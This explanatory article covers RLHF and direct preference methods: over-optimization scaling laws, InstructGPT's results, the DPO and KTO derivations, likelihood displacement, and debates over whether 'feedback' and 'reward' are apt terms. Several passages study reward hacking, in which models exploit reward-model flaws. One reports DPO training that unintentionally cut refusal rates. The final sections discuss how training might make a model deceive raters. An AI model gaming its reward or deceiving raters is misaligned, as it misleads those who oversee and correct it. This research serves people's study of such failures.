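Later work has found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, in that setting, a language model with 6.9 billion weights over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. It also notes that Gao and colleagues' result on language model size is based on only two sizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes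 that over-optimization persists across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished responses.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

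√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of ln M and K is smaller sets the limit. If K is well below ln M, the developers are leaving improvements unused, and if it is well above, they risk over-optimization.

To test the rule, the researchers had a 70-billion-weight reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on those labels. For each proxy, they found which n, up to 8,192, gave the highest gold score in best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held, with a looser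 fit, when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent. That would help explain how InstructGPT could perform so well with 33,000 rankings, and it suggests that collecting many more would have brought modest gains. But Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements, and they only selected or reweighted finished responses, without training a language model on the scores.

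### What did the method achieve?

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked raters to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with RLHF 61 percent of the time. They preferred the output of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43 percent of the time.

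RLHF made the summaries longer, and the added length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-weight RLHF model's improvement over its imitation-trained counterpart. Even after adjustment for length, raters preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own about 65 percent of the time. The model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its summarization training had used only Reddit posts.

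Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 ± 3 percent of the time, but some of that advantage came from GPT-3's difficulty in recognizing instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues added worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71 ± 4 percent. Even with these examples, raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

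On closed tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, a response should contain only information from the prompt. Invented facts appeared in 41 percent of GPT-3's responses to such tasks and in 21 percent of InstructGPT's.

InstructGPT's results on toxicity and bias were weaker. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, which is consistent with its having become better at following instructions of any kind. It did not improve significantly on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias.

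RLHF also lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. They reduced it by adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text. This raised scores on every benchmark without lowering raters' preference for the model. InstructGPT then scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still below it on the other three. Raising β instead worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

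### The raters judged the results too

InstructGPT's main result is based on judgments by the same group of about 40 contractors whose rankings trained it. OpenAI selected them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. A model that had learned only the contractors' tastes would also do well when they judged it.

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did.

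As a second check, the researchers divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose judgements they had been trained on. Individual taste therefore had only a small influence on the reward models.

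Both checks are good evidence that InstructGPT didn't simply fit the quirks of particular raters. But the held-out raters came from the same two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, so the model may still have fit preferences that people hired this way tend to share. The raters also hadn't written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

The automatic tests avoid this problem, and their results were more mixed. Toxicity, as measured by a classifier, also fell when prompts asked for respectful language. But scores on the bias tests did not improve, and scores on several standard benchmarks fell.

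## Can a model be trained on the judgements without a separate scoring model?

The simplest way to do without a reward model is filtering, in which developers train the language model to imitate only the responses that raters preferred, just as they would train it on demonstrations. In a related method, rejection sampling, the model writes many responses to each prompt and developers train it on the best ones. This avoids reinforcement learning, but developers usually still use a reward model to pick the best responses, because there are too many for people to read.

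### What filtering throws away

Suppose two answers to a history question open with the same needless apology, and the rater rejects the second because it gives a wrong date. Training the model to imitate only the first answer makes both the right date and the apology more likely. The wrong date becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1, which also makes every other alternative less likely. Without the second answer, the data no longer show which mistake the rater noticed.

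In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried filtering on summaries of Reddit posts. Their starting model was already trained on human-written summaries, and further training on the preferred responses did not significantly improve it.

Using the rejected responses doesn't always add much, though. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.4 to 30 billion weights and found that, up to 7 billion, methods that also used the rejected responses gained almost nothing over imitating the preferred ones. They expected larger gains with stronger starting models. They also tried training models to imitate both kinds of response, with a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each, then prompting the finished model with the "good" marker. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the difference between the two responses, did at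 least as well as this method at every size and significantly better from 13 billion weights up.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal model, p = p_ref × e^(r/β) / Z(x), also works in reverse. Dividing both sides by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the score:

r(x, y) = β × ln( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

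If a language model is ideal for some set of scores, its own probabilities therefore contain those scores, apart from the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's cancels the term:

margin = β × [ ln( p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred) ) − ln( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ) ]

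The two-response example from the previous section shows this. With β at 1, training raised B's probability from 0.2 to 0.405 and lowered A's from 0.8 to 0.595. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is about 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A. These differ by 1, as do the reward scores of 2 and 1. Adding ln Z(x), which is 1.30 here, to each logarithm gives the scores themselves.

DPO puts this margin into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

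loss = −ln σ(margin)

Training adjusts the language model's weights to lower this loss. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response's log-probability is 2 higher than under the reference model, and the rejected response's is 3 lower. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

| Change in preferred response's log-probability | Change in rejected response's log-probability | Margin | Predicted probability | Loss |
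|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the preferred response is 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as probable. In the third, both are less probable than they were. The preferred response has 37 percent of its original probability, and the rejected one has 0.25 percent. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability.

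Each update raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The update is weighted by β × (1 − σ(margin)), which is the weight used in reward-model training multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate. In the history example, the shared apology now has no effect on the loss, because its tokens come first in both answers and so have equal probabilities that cancel.

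DPO needs only the model in training and the frozen reference model, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO removes the error a reward model makes on unfamiliar responses, but still assumes that pairwise choices can be reduced to one score per response. A variant called SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length, to counter a bias towards long answers. Another variant, ORPO, combines imitation and comparison in a single stage of training.

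### When both responses become less likely

Many researchers have observed the outcome in the table's last row, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When both responses become less probable, other responses must become more probable, and raters may never have judged those.

Their smallest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and trained it with DPO to prefer one answer to another. When Meta's Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. This was mostly harmless, because variants such as "yes" became more likely. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

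The subtraction that makes DPO work also causes this effect. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other largely cancel out, and what remains can favour an unrelated or opposite word. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's hidden states to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were, then trained on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The more similar the responses in a pair were, the further the preferred response's probability fell, while in the least similar pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

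They then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and an automatic judge labelled refusals as better. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a second automatic model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead.

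Razin and colleagues don't claim that this happens in every case. DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, which suggests that the probability often moves to responses that are just as good. That is less likely in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found the effect on test data, which the model wasn't trained on.

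Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. DPO is derived from a KL penalty that covers all possible responses, but they prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Under this narrower penalty, the ideal model gives every response in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset scores at least as high. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the reference on responses outside the dataset.

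They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons of Reddit summaries, going through the data four times. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63 percent became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8 percent of the time after one pass, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four. A modified loss, which pulls harder towards the reference model as a response's probability falls, kept the figure near 51 percent throughout, hardly an improvement on the starting model. These win rates come from one model and one dataset, with β at only 0.01, and they don't separate displacement from other effects of training too long.

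A common remedy is to add to the DPO loss an imitation term, which directly rewards the model for keeping the preferred response probable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preferred responses lost little probability under such a loss, though the experiment didn't include a run without the term for comparison. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding the term stopped refusals from falling, but selecting pairs with more distinct responses raised refusals further. Another variant, IPO, aims for a fixed margin between the responses so that the gap doesn't keep growing, but the single-prompt experiments showed displacement with IPO too.

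### Training on single labels

DPO requires comparisons between two answers, which chatbot users seldom make. They are more likely to click a thumbs up or thumbs down beside a single answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from these single labels. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

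In KTO, c is the change in a response's log-probability against the reference model, and z is the reference point. With equal weight on good and bad examples, the loss is

loss = 1 − σ(β × (c − z)) if the label is good, and 1 − σ(β × (z − c)) if it is bad

The reference point, z, is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. If the model makes a good response more likely only by drifting from the reference model in general, z rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Computing z exactly would require the model to write new responses, so the program roughly estimates it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

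With z at 0 and β at 0.1, a good response whose log-probability has risen by 2 has a loss of 0.450, and a bad one whose log-probability has fallen by 3 has a loss of 0.426. If the changes are instead −1 and −6, the losses are 0.525 and 0.354. KTO gives the good response a higher loss for becoming less likely, but the totals, 0.876 and 0.879, are almost equal. Single labels therefore don't rule out displacement, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that good and bad responses can both become less likely if the training steps are too large.

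KTO also treats surprising examples differently from DPO. If β × (c − z) is −3 for a response labelled good, the push under KTO is only 0.045, while a comparison with a margin of −3 produces a push of 0.953 under DPO. Both figures leave out the factor β that the two methods share. KTO therefore largely ignores examples whose labels contradict the model's current probabilities. This helps when a label is wrong, but the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

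Most labels in the KTO experiments came from comparisons, with the preferred response marked good and the rejected one bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption, since both responses may be good or both bad. KTO still did about as well as DPO or better. Without prior training on preferred responses, it beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, though the difference was significant only for the smallest and largest. There was no significant difference on Pythia, another family of models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 39.0 percent before either method, 40.0 percent after DPO and 53.5 percent after KTO.

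To check that KTO wasn't relying on pairs hidden in its training data, the researchers discarded up to 90 percent of the good examples and gave the rest more weight. The 7-billion-weight Llama model still did better than when it was trained with DPO on the full data. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72 percent of the data. The resulting model beat the benchmark responses 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

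KTO suits data in which each output is labelled good or bad on its own, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one when there are ten bad examples for every good one. For existing comparisons, they recommend DPO if the judgements are consistent and KTO if they contain many errors or contradictions. *MR-Align* (2025) applied KTO's approach to factual accuracy in reasoning models, citing its tolerance of unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

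### Fixed and fresh responses

The first comparisons between DPO and RLHF favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. The DPO model won about 61 percent of the time, and the model trained by RLHF with PPO won about 57 percent. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

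These models had at most 6 billion weights, and the comparison was weaker for dialogue. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the base model it was trained from, so they used the best of 128 responses, picked by a reward model, as a stand-in for RLHF. DPO did about as well as this stand-in.

Later work suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the choice of loss. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, while in RLHF the reward model scores responses the current model has just written. As training changes the model, the responses in a fixed set become less like its own. For example, if the model starts ending every answer with an invented quotation and no response in the set does that, the set contains no judgement against the habit. A reward model can still score these new answers, though it may score them wrongly.

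Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem showing that methods like DPO are guaranteed to reach the ideal model only if their data covers the responses of every model that training might produce. For the same guarantee, methods that use fresh responses only need data covering the ideal model's responses.

Experiments mostly show that DPO works better on fresh responses than on a fixed set. *Humanline* (2025) cites evidence that PPO trained on a fixed set performs about as well as ordinary DPO, and that DPO on fresh responses closes much, but not all, of the gap with ordinary PPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO on fresh responses beat DPO on a fixed set by a wide margin and slightly outperformed GRPO. Refreshing the responses only every few training steps also beat the fixed set. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language,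 Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Xu and colleagues found repeated rounds of DPO more effective than training on static data, but DPO still failed to improve performance on harder tasks such as writing code.

Fresh responses also need fresh judgements, and people can't judge thousands of responses between training steps. A reward model or another automatic judge normally does it instead, so DPO loses much of its simplicity. The automatic judge's errors can also build up. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight model, EuroLLM, and tested it on Danish tasks. DPO on a fixed set of responses improved the average result by about 0.6 points, while DPO on fresh responses stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. Both versions used an outside reward model, and the paper attributes the difference to live scoring, which let the language model exploit the reward model's biases as it changed.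 A compromise is to work in rounds, where the current model writes a batch of responses, people or a reward model judge them, and DPO then trains the model on those judgements.

Few companies disclose whether they use these methods, but some large models released in 2024 used direct preference training. Razin and colleagues list Llama 3 among the method's successes, and Pipano and colleagues list Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B among those that observed displacement. Research papers from 2025 and 2026 still use DPO, often with an imitation term or fresh responses, and some use KTO. These papers don't show how often commercial developers choose these methods over a separate reward model.

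## Why is this described as learning from feedback, and how well does the description fit?

"Reinforcement learning from human feedback" combines two older technical terms. Psychologists use "reinforcement" for anything, such as a treat, that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did. Engineers use "feedback" for a signal that lets a machine correct itself. Language model researchers took both terms from research on robots and games.

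### From animal training to chatbots

The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by reinforcing behaviour that came closer and closer to what he wanted, a technique called shaping. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, applied the idea to computer programs. In their system, TAMER, a person watched a program play a game and pressed "p" to approve of a move or "n" to disapprove. People training it to play Tetris were told they could press a key several times in a row to give a stronger signal.

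Others had already used people's reactions to train programs. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, cites work from 2001 by Isbell and colleagues, whose program Cobot took part in an online chat world and treated users' reactions as its reward. TAMER instead learned to predict the reactions. It estimated how the trainer would respond to each possible placement of a Tetris piece and chose the placement with the highest estimate. If the estimate was 0.4 and the trainer's signal was 1, the program adjusted its weights to reduce the error of 0.6. If the trainer pressed nothing, the program made no adjustment, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention.

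Nine people trained programs to play Tetris this way. By the third game, their programs cleared about 66 lines per game on average. An earlier program that learned from the game's own score had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But most of the trainers stopped giving signals by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get the program to play any better. Automatic methods eventually did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

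TAMER's predictor served much the same purpose as a reward model. In Tetris, however, a program can score every possible move and choose the best one. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so RLHF needs a further stage that trains the model to produce high-scoring ones.

Knox and Stone initially called the human signal "reinforcement" to distinguish it from the "reward" that a game calculates, because they thought the two contained different information. A trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it will lead, so TAMER only had to choose the move with the highest predicted approval. A program that learns from the final score has to work out which of its earlier moves helped. A year later, in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they called the human signal "feedback".

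The term "human feedback" had appeared in a paper title by January 2017, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Five months later, Christiano and colleagues published work on robots and Atari games that used "human preferences" in the title and "human feedback" in much of the text. Ziegler and colleagues also used "human preferences" in their 2019 title, but Stiennon and colleagues used "human feedback" in theirs in 2020, as did Ouyang and colleagues in 2022.

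Christiano and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that others had considered the basic approach before, although histories of RLHF often begin that year. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, lists their paper as the earliest source. Christiano and colleagues wanted to make the approach work for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could judge, which meant reducing the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude.

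"Preferences" was the more exact word. It describes what the raters supply, whereas "feedback" could mean several things, some of which RLHF doesn't involve.

### Three meanings of feedback

In engineering, feedback is a measurement of what a system has done that affects what it does next. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In schools and offices, feedback usually means comments. A teacher might write that an essay gives the wrong date for a treaty and takes too long to reach its point. People also use the word for a mark without comments, such as 6 out of 10, which shows how good the essay was but not what to change.

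Raters in RLHF provide something like a mark without corrections. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call this evaluative feedback and contrast it with instructive feedback, which gives the correct action. *Evaluative Feedback*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that evaluative feedback depends entirely on what the learner did, while instructive feedback is the same regardless. A demonstration is instructive because it supplies the words to imitate. A comparison only evaluates two existing responses, and the best answer may resemble neither.

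A comparison also contains very little information. A choice between two responses gives at most one bit, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The order of four responses gives at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and the order of nine gives at most 18.5. Even if InstructGPT's raters had ranked nine responses to each of the 33,207 prompts, their rankings would fit in 77 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file with about 13,000 words. The responses contain far more information, but a model wrote most of them.

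Evaluative feedback has an advantage over comments because, as Knox and Stone point out, a trainer sometimes knows that a program did well or badly without being able to tell why. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, though they hadn't tested this. If so, the same mark means different things early and late in training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* criticizes TAMER for assuming that a trainer's signals don't depend on how well the program currently behaves. Comparisons avoid some of this problem because one person judges both responses at the same time.

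### Who learns, and from whom?

In RLHF, the reward model learns most directly from people. Raters' demonstrations also train the language model, but their rankings affect it only through the reward model's scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the rankings, so "learning from human feedback" describes DPO better than RLHF, even though DPO has no reinforcement learning stage.

The training program uses the ratings to calculate changes to the models' weights. The models don't read the ratings as a student reads a mark, because their input is only the prompt and the response. Exceptions include the training with "good" and "bad" markers described earlier, which adds ratings to the text that the model processes.

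In the last stage of RLHF, the score of each response affects what the language model writes next. This loop fits the engineering sense of feedback quite well, although it doesn't include any people.

People can be part of a larger, slower loop. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the robot at the same time, so new human judgements kept arriving as the robot's behaviour changed. With language models, developers more often collect judgements in batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a fourth stage after demonstrations, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, in which developers evaluate the trained model, collect examples of new failures and repeat the process. If a team collects only one set of rankings, the raters never find out how their judgements affected the model and cannot correct the effect.

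The feedback loop ends with training. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a system with a training cut-off goes on acting afterwards but no longer learns, whereas people do both at once. A chatbot can still appear to learn, because a correction becomes part of the prompt. If a user points out a wrong date, the chatbot may apologize and use the right date for the rest of the conversation, but its weights have not changed, and the mistake may return in a new conversation.

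### Is it reinforcement learning?

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left earlier that year, questioned the "reinforcement learning" half of the name. *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024) compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo played games and was scored on winning, which is the actual aim of Go. Its training made winning moves more likely until it could beat the best human players.

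Karpathy then imagines training AlphaGo by RLHF. Developers would show people pairs of board positions and ask which they liked better. After collecting perhaps 100,000 comparisons, they would train a reward model to imitate these judgments, which he calls a "vibe check", and then train the program to reach positions that the reward model scores highly.

He expects two things to go wrong. People's impressions of a position may be mistaken, so the program would learn to please them rather than to win. The second problem, which he considers much worse, is that the program would soon find odd positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that get a very high score. He writes that the same thing happens with language models, and a model may begin to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training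 data, but the language model will find others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving.

The over-optimization experiments described earlier support this part of his argument. The Tetris results also support it, since human approval helped TAMER improve quickly at first, but programs that used the game's own score eventually played far better.

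Karpathy still thinks RLHF is useful, mainly because people find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one. He also thinks a strong reward model can detect invented facts and give them low scores, which would train the language model to avoid them.

Whether RLHF is "actual" reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning what to do in order to maximize a numerical reward. This covers RLHF, because the number doesn't have to come from a game or measure the right thing. Karpathy's complaint is about the quality of the score.

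His comparison also suits some tasks better than others. People's opinions don't determine who wins a game of Go or whether a software installation works, but a joke fails if nobody finds it funny. People's reactions are part of the aim for jokes, and to some extent for poems and summaries. Even so, the raters may react differently from other readers, and the reward model may predict the raters' reactions badly.

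*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action changes the world and the learner has to deal with the consequences, which may include a robot slipping or an opponent making an unexpected move. When a language model writes a token, the new situation is just the old text plus that token. If the program also divides the reward equally among the tokens in a response, the problem reduces to a *contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward.

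Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning is close to supervised fine-tuning. The two updates for a response y are

fine-tuning on y: step size × gradient of ln p(y | x)

reinforcement learning: step size × advantage × gradient of ln p(y | x)

If the advantage is 1, the update is the same as in training on demonstrations. In the earlier GRPO example, the four responses had advantages of −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. GRPO in effect trains the model to imitate its own two better responses, the best one twice as strongly as the other, and to move away from the two worse ones. Unlike in training on demonstrations, the model writes the examples itself and keeps writing new ones as it changes.

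The argument fits PPO less exactly, because PPO's value function gives different tokens in a response different advantages.

These two criticisms differ on what counts as real reinforcement learning. Karpathy's criterion is a reliable score, so training on mathematics problems with checked answers should qualify. *RL in Name Only?*, prompted by DeepSeek's R1, examines that kind of training and argues that it is still mostly supervised learning.

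Karpathy also wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly achieved actual reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Training with checked answers has since become common. Lambert writes that countless model releases use it, in *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, another chapter of his textbook. But a program can't check a summary or a joke the way it checks a sum, so this progress answers only part of the objection. Karpathy has since become more doubtful about reinforcement learning for language models, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

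### A dog and a biscuit

People who explain RLHF to beginners often compare it to training a dog. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting sits more often over time. The comparison correctly suggests that the training makes some behaviour more common without explaining anything to the learner. But it also suggests that the model receives something it likes and behaves well to get more.

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, argues that it is a mistake to think the model receives a reward during training. The reward is used to calculate changes to the model's weights. Ringer writes that if the model were conscious, training would be like waking up with no memories, doing something, falling unconscious and waking up again slightly altered, without ever being given a reward.

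Ringer proposes selective breeding as a better comparison. A breeder tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, the breeder has dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit for sitting or had a reason to want one.

The difference affects how people reason about deception. A common argument is that a model wants reward, notices that it can get more by fooling the raters, and therefore becomes deceptive. Ringer splits this into two possibilities. Raters may approve of misleading answers because they don't know enough to see the problem, and training then makes such answers more common, whether or not the model has any goal. Or training may produce a model that pursues a goal, and that model might deceive people as a means to it. The second possibility requires an extra step, in which training gives the model a goal. The dog comparison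 hides this step because a dog already wants something before training starts.

Ringer illustrates selection with CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Training had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, because both earned the same reward.

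In the comments on Ringer's post, readers defended the comparison with a dog. One pointed out that a dog's brain doesn't get the biscuit either. Signals from the tongue and nose cause chemical changes in the brain that make sitting more likely, which is not so different from an algorithm adjusting weights. A well-trained dog also keeps sitting after the biscuits stop. Another reader thought the comparison would explain CoinRun just as well. If the answer to every sum in training is 6, a dog that puts its paw on the 6 each time hasn't necessarily learned arithmetic.

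The breeding comparison has problems of its own. Developers usually keep one model and change it in small steps, rather than producing 100 models and discarding most of them. One commenter warned that talk of selection makes it sound as if training could find any model that would score well, when it can only reach models through a series of small improvements. Evolution has a similar limit, as another reader pointed out. But a breeder has to wait for chance differences between animals, while a training algorithm calculates how each weight should change to make a particular response more or less likely. In RLHF, the chance variation is among the responses that one model writes.

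The dog comparison better shows that one learner changes gradually, while the breeding comparison better shows that the learner doesn't need to want anything. Neither includes a counterpart to the reward model, which supplies nearly all the rewards.

### Does a trained model pursue reward?

Ringer's post restates part of an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Turner claims that programs trained by reinforcement learning generally won't come to care about reward above all else, and that reward isn't best understood as a statement of what is good. He says reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network, and suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" instead, because the word "reward" makes people think of pleasure.

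Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the success, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why it would press the button itself, since its training has strengthened decisions about rubbish but never any about the button.

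One objection is that training selects for programs that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce programs that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive success as such. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

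That reply weakens the objection but doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour reward-seeking because it helps with every task, and so gets reinforced more often than a habit that helps with only one. Turner raises the same possibility for programs trained on a broad mix of tasks, but he answers that such training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves.

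Language models raise another difficulty because they have processed a great deal of text about rewards, grades and AI training before RLHF begins, whereas Turner's robot has to discover what reward is. If a model already produces reasoning about how to score well, and that reasoning leads to high-scoring answers, training can strengthen the reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what difference pretraining makes. A later note limits his essay to a class of methods that includes PPO.

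The statement that the model doesn't receive a reward describes the algorithm, and it is accurate for the language model in PPO and GRPO. However, one commenter on Ringer's post observed that PPO's value function learns directly from the rewards. In many systems the value function shares weights with the language model, so information about rewards affects the language model too. The statement that the model doesn't pursue reward is a prediction about what training produces. It doesn't follow from the first statement, because a system that never receives a reward could still learn to behave as if it were seeking one.

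Turner's second claim is also less convincing for RLHF than for a person with a button. A reward model's scores estimate which responses people would prefer, so they do indicate which response is better, according to the raters. During training, the same scores also serve as multipliers that change the weights.

### Marks, thumbs, critics and masks

Another common analogy is a teacher marking essays. As in RLHF, the teacher judges the whole essay after it is finished. But a student can ask why the mark was low, whereas the reward model is trained only on which answer the rater preferred. Suppose a rater rejects the longer of two answers because it gives a wrong date. That ranking fits "prefer short answers" as well as "prefer correct dates", and the reward model needs many other comparisons, in which length and accuracy vary separately, to distinguish them. The analogy also suggests that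 a person marks every essay. A closer match to RLHF would be a teacher who ranks a few sets of essays and leaves all later marking to an assistant who has studied those rankings.

The part of this process that the public sees is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. People's judgements can be this simple, and KTO can train on them almost as they are. A click has no effect on the model's weights until a developer includes it in a later round of training, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs for a 2025 update of GPT-4o, though users may think it changes the chatbot immediately. They may also think that most of the training feedback comes from users' clicks, but InstructGPT's rankings, for instance, came from hired contractors. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, which can look like learning from feedback but doesn't change the weights either.

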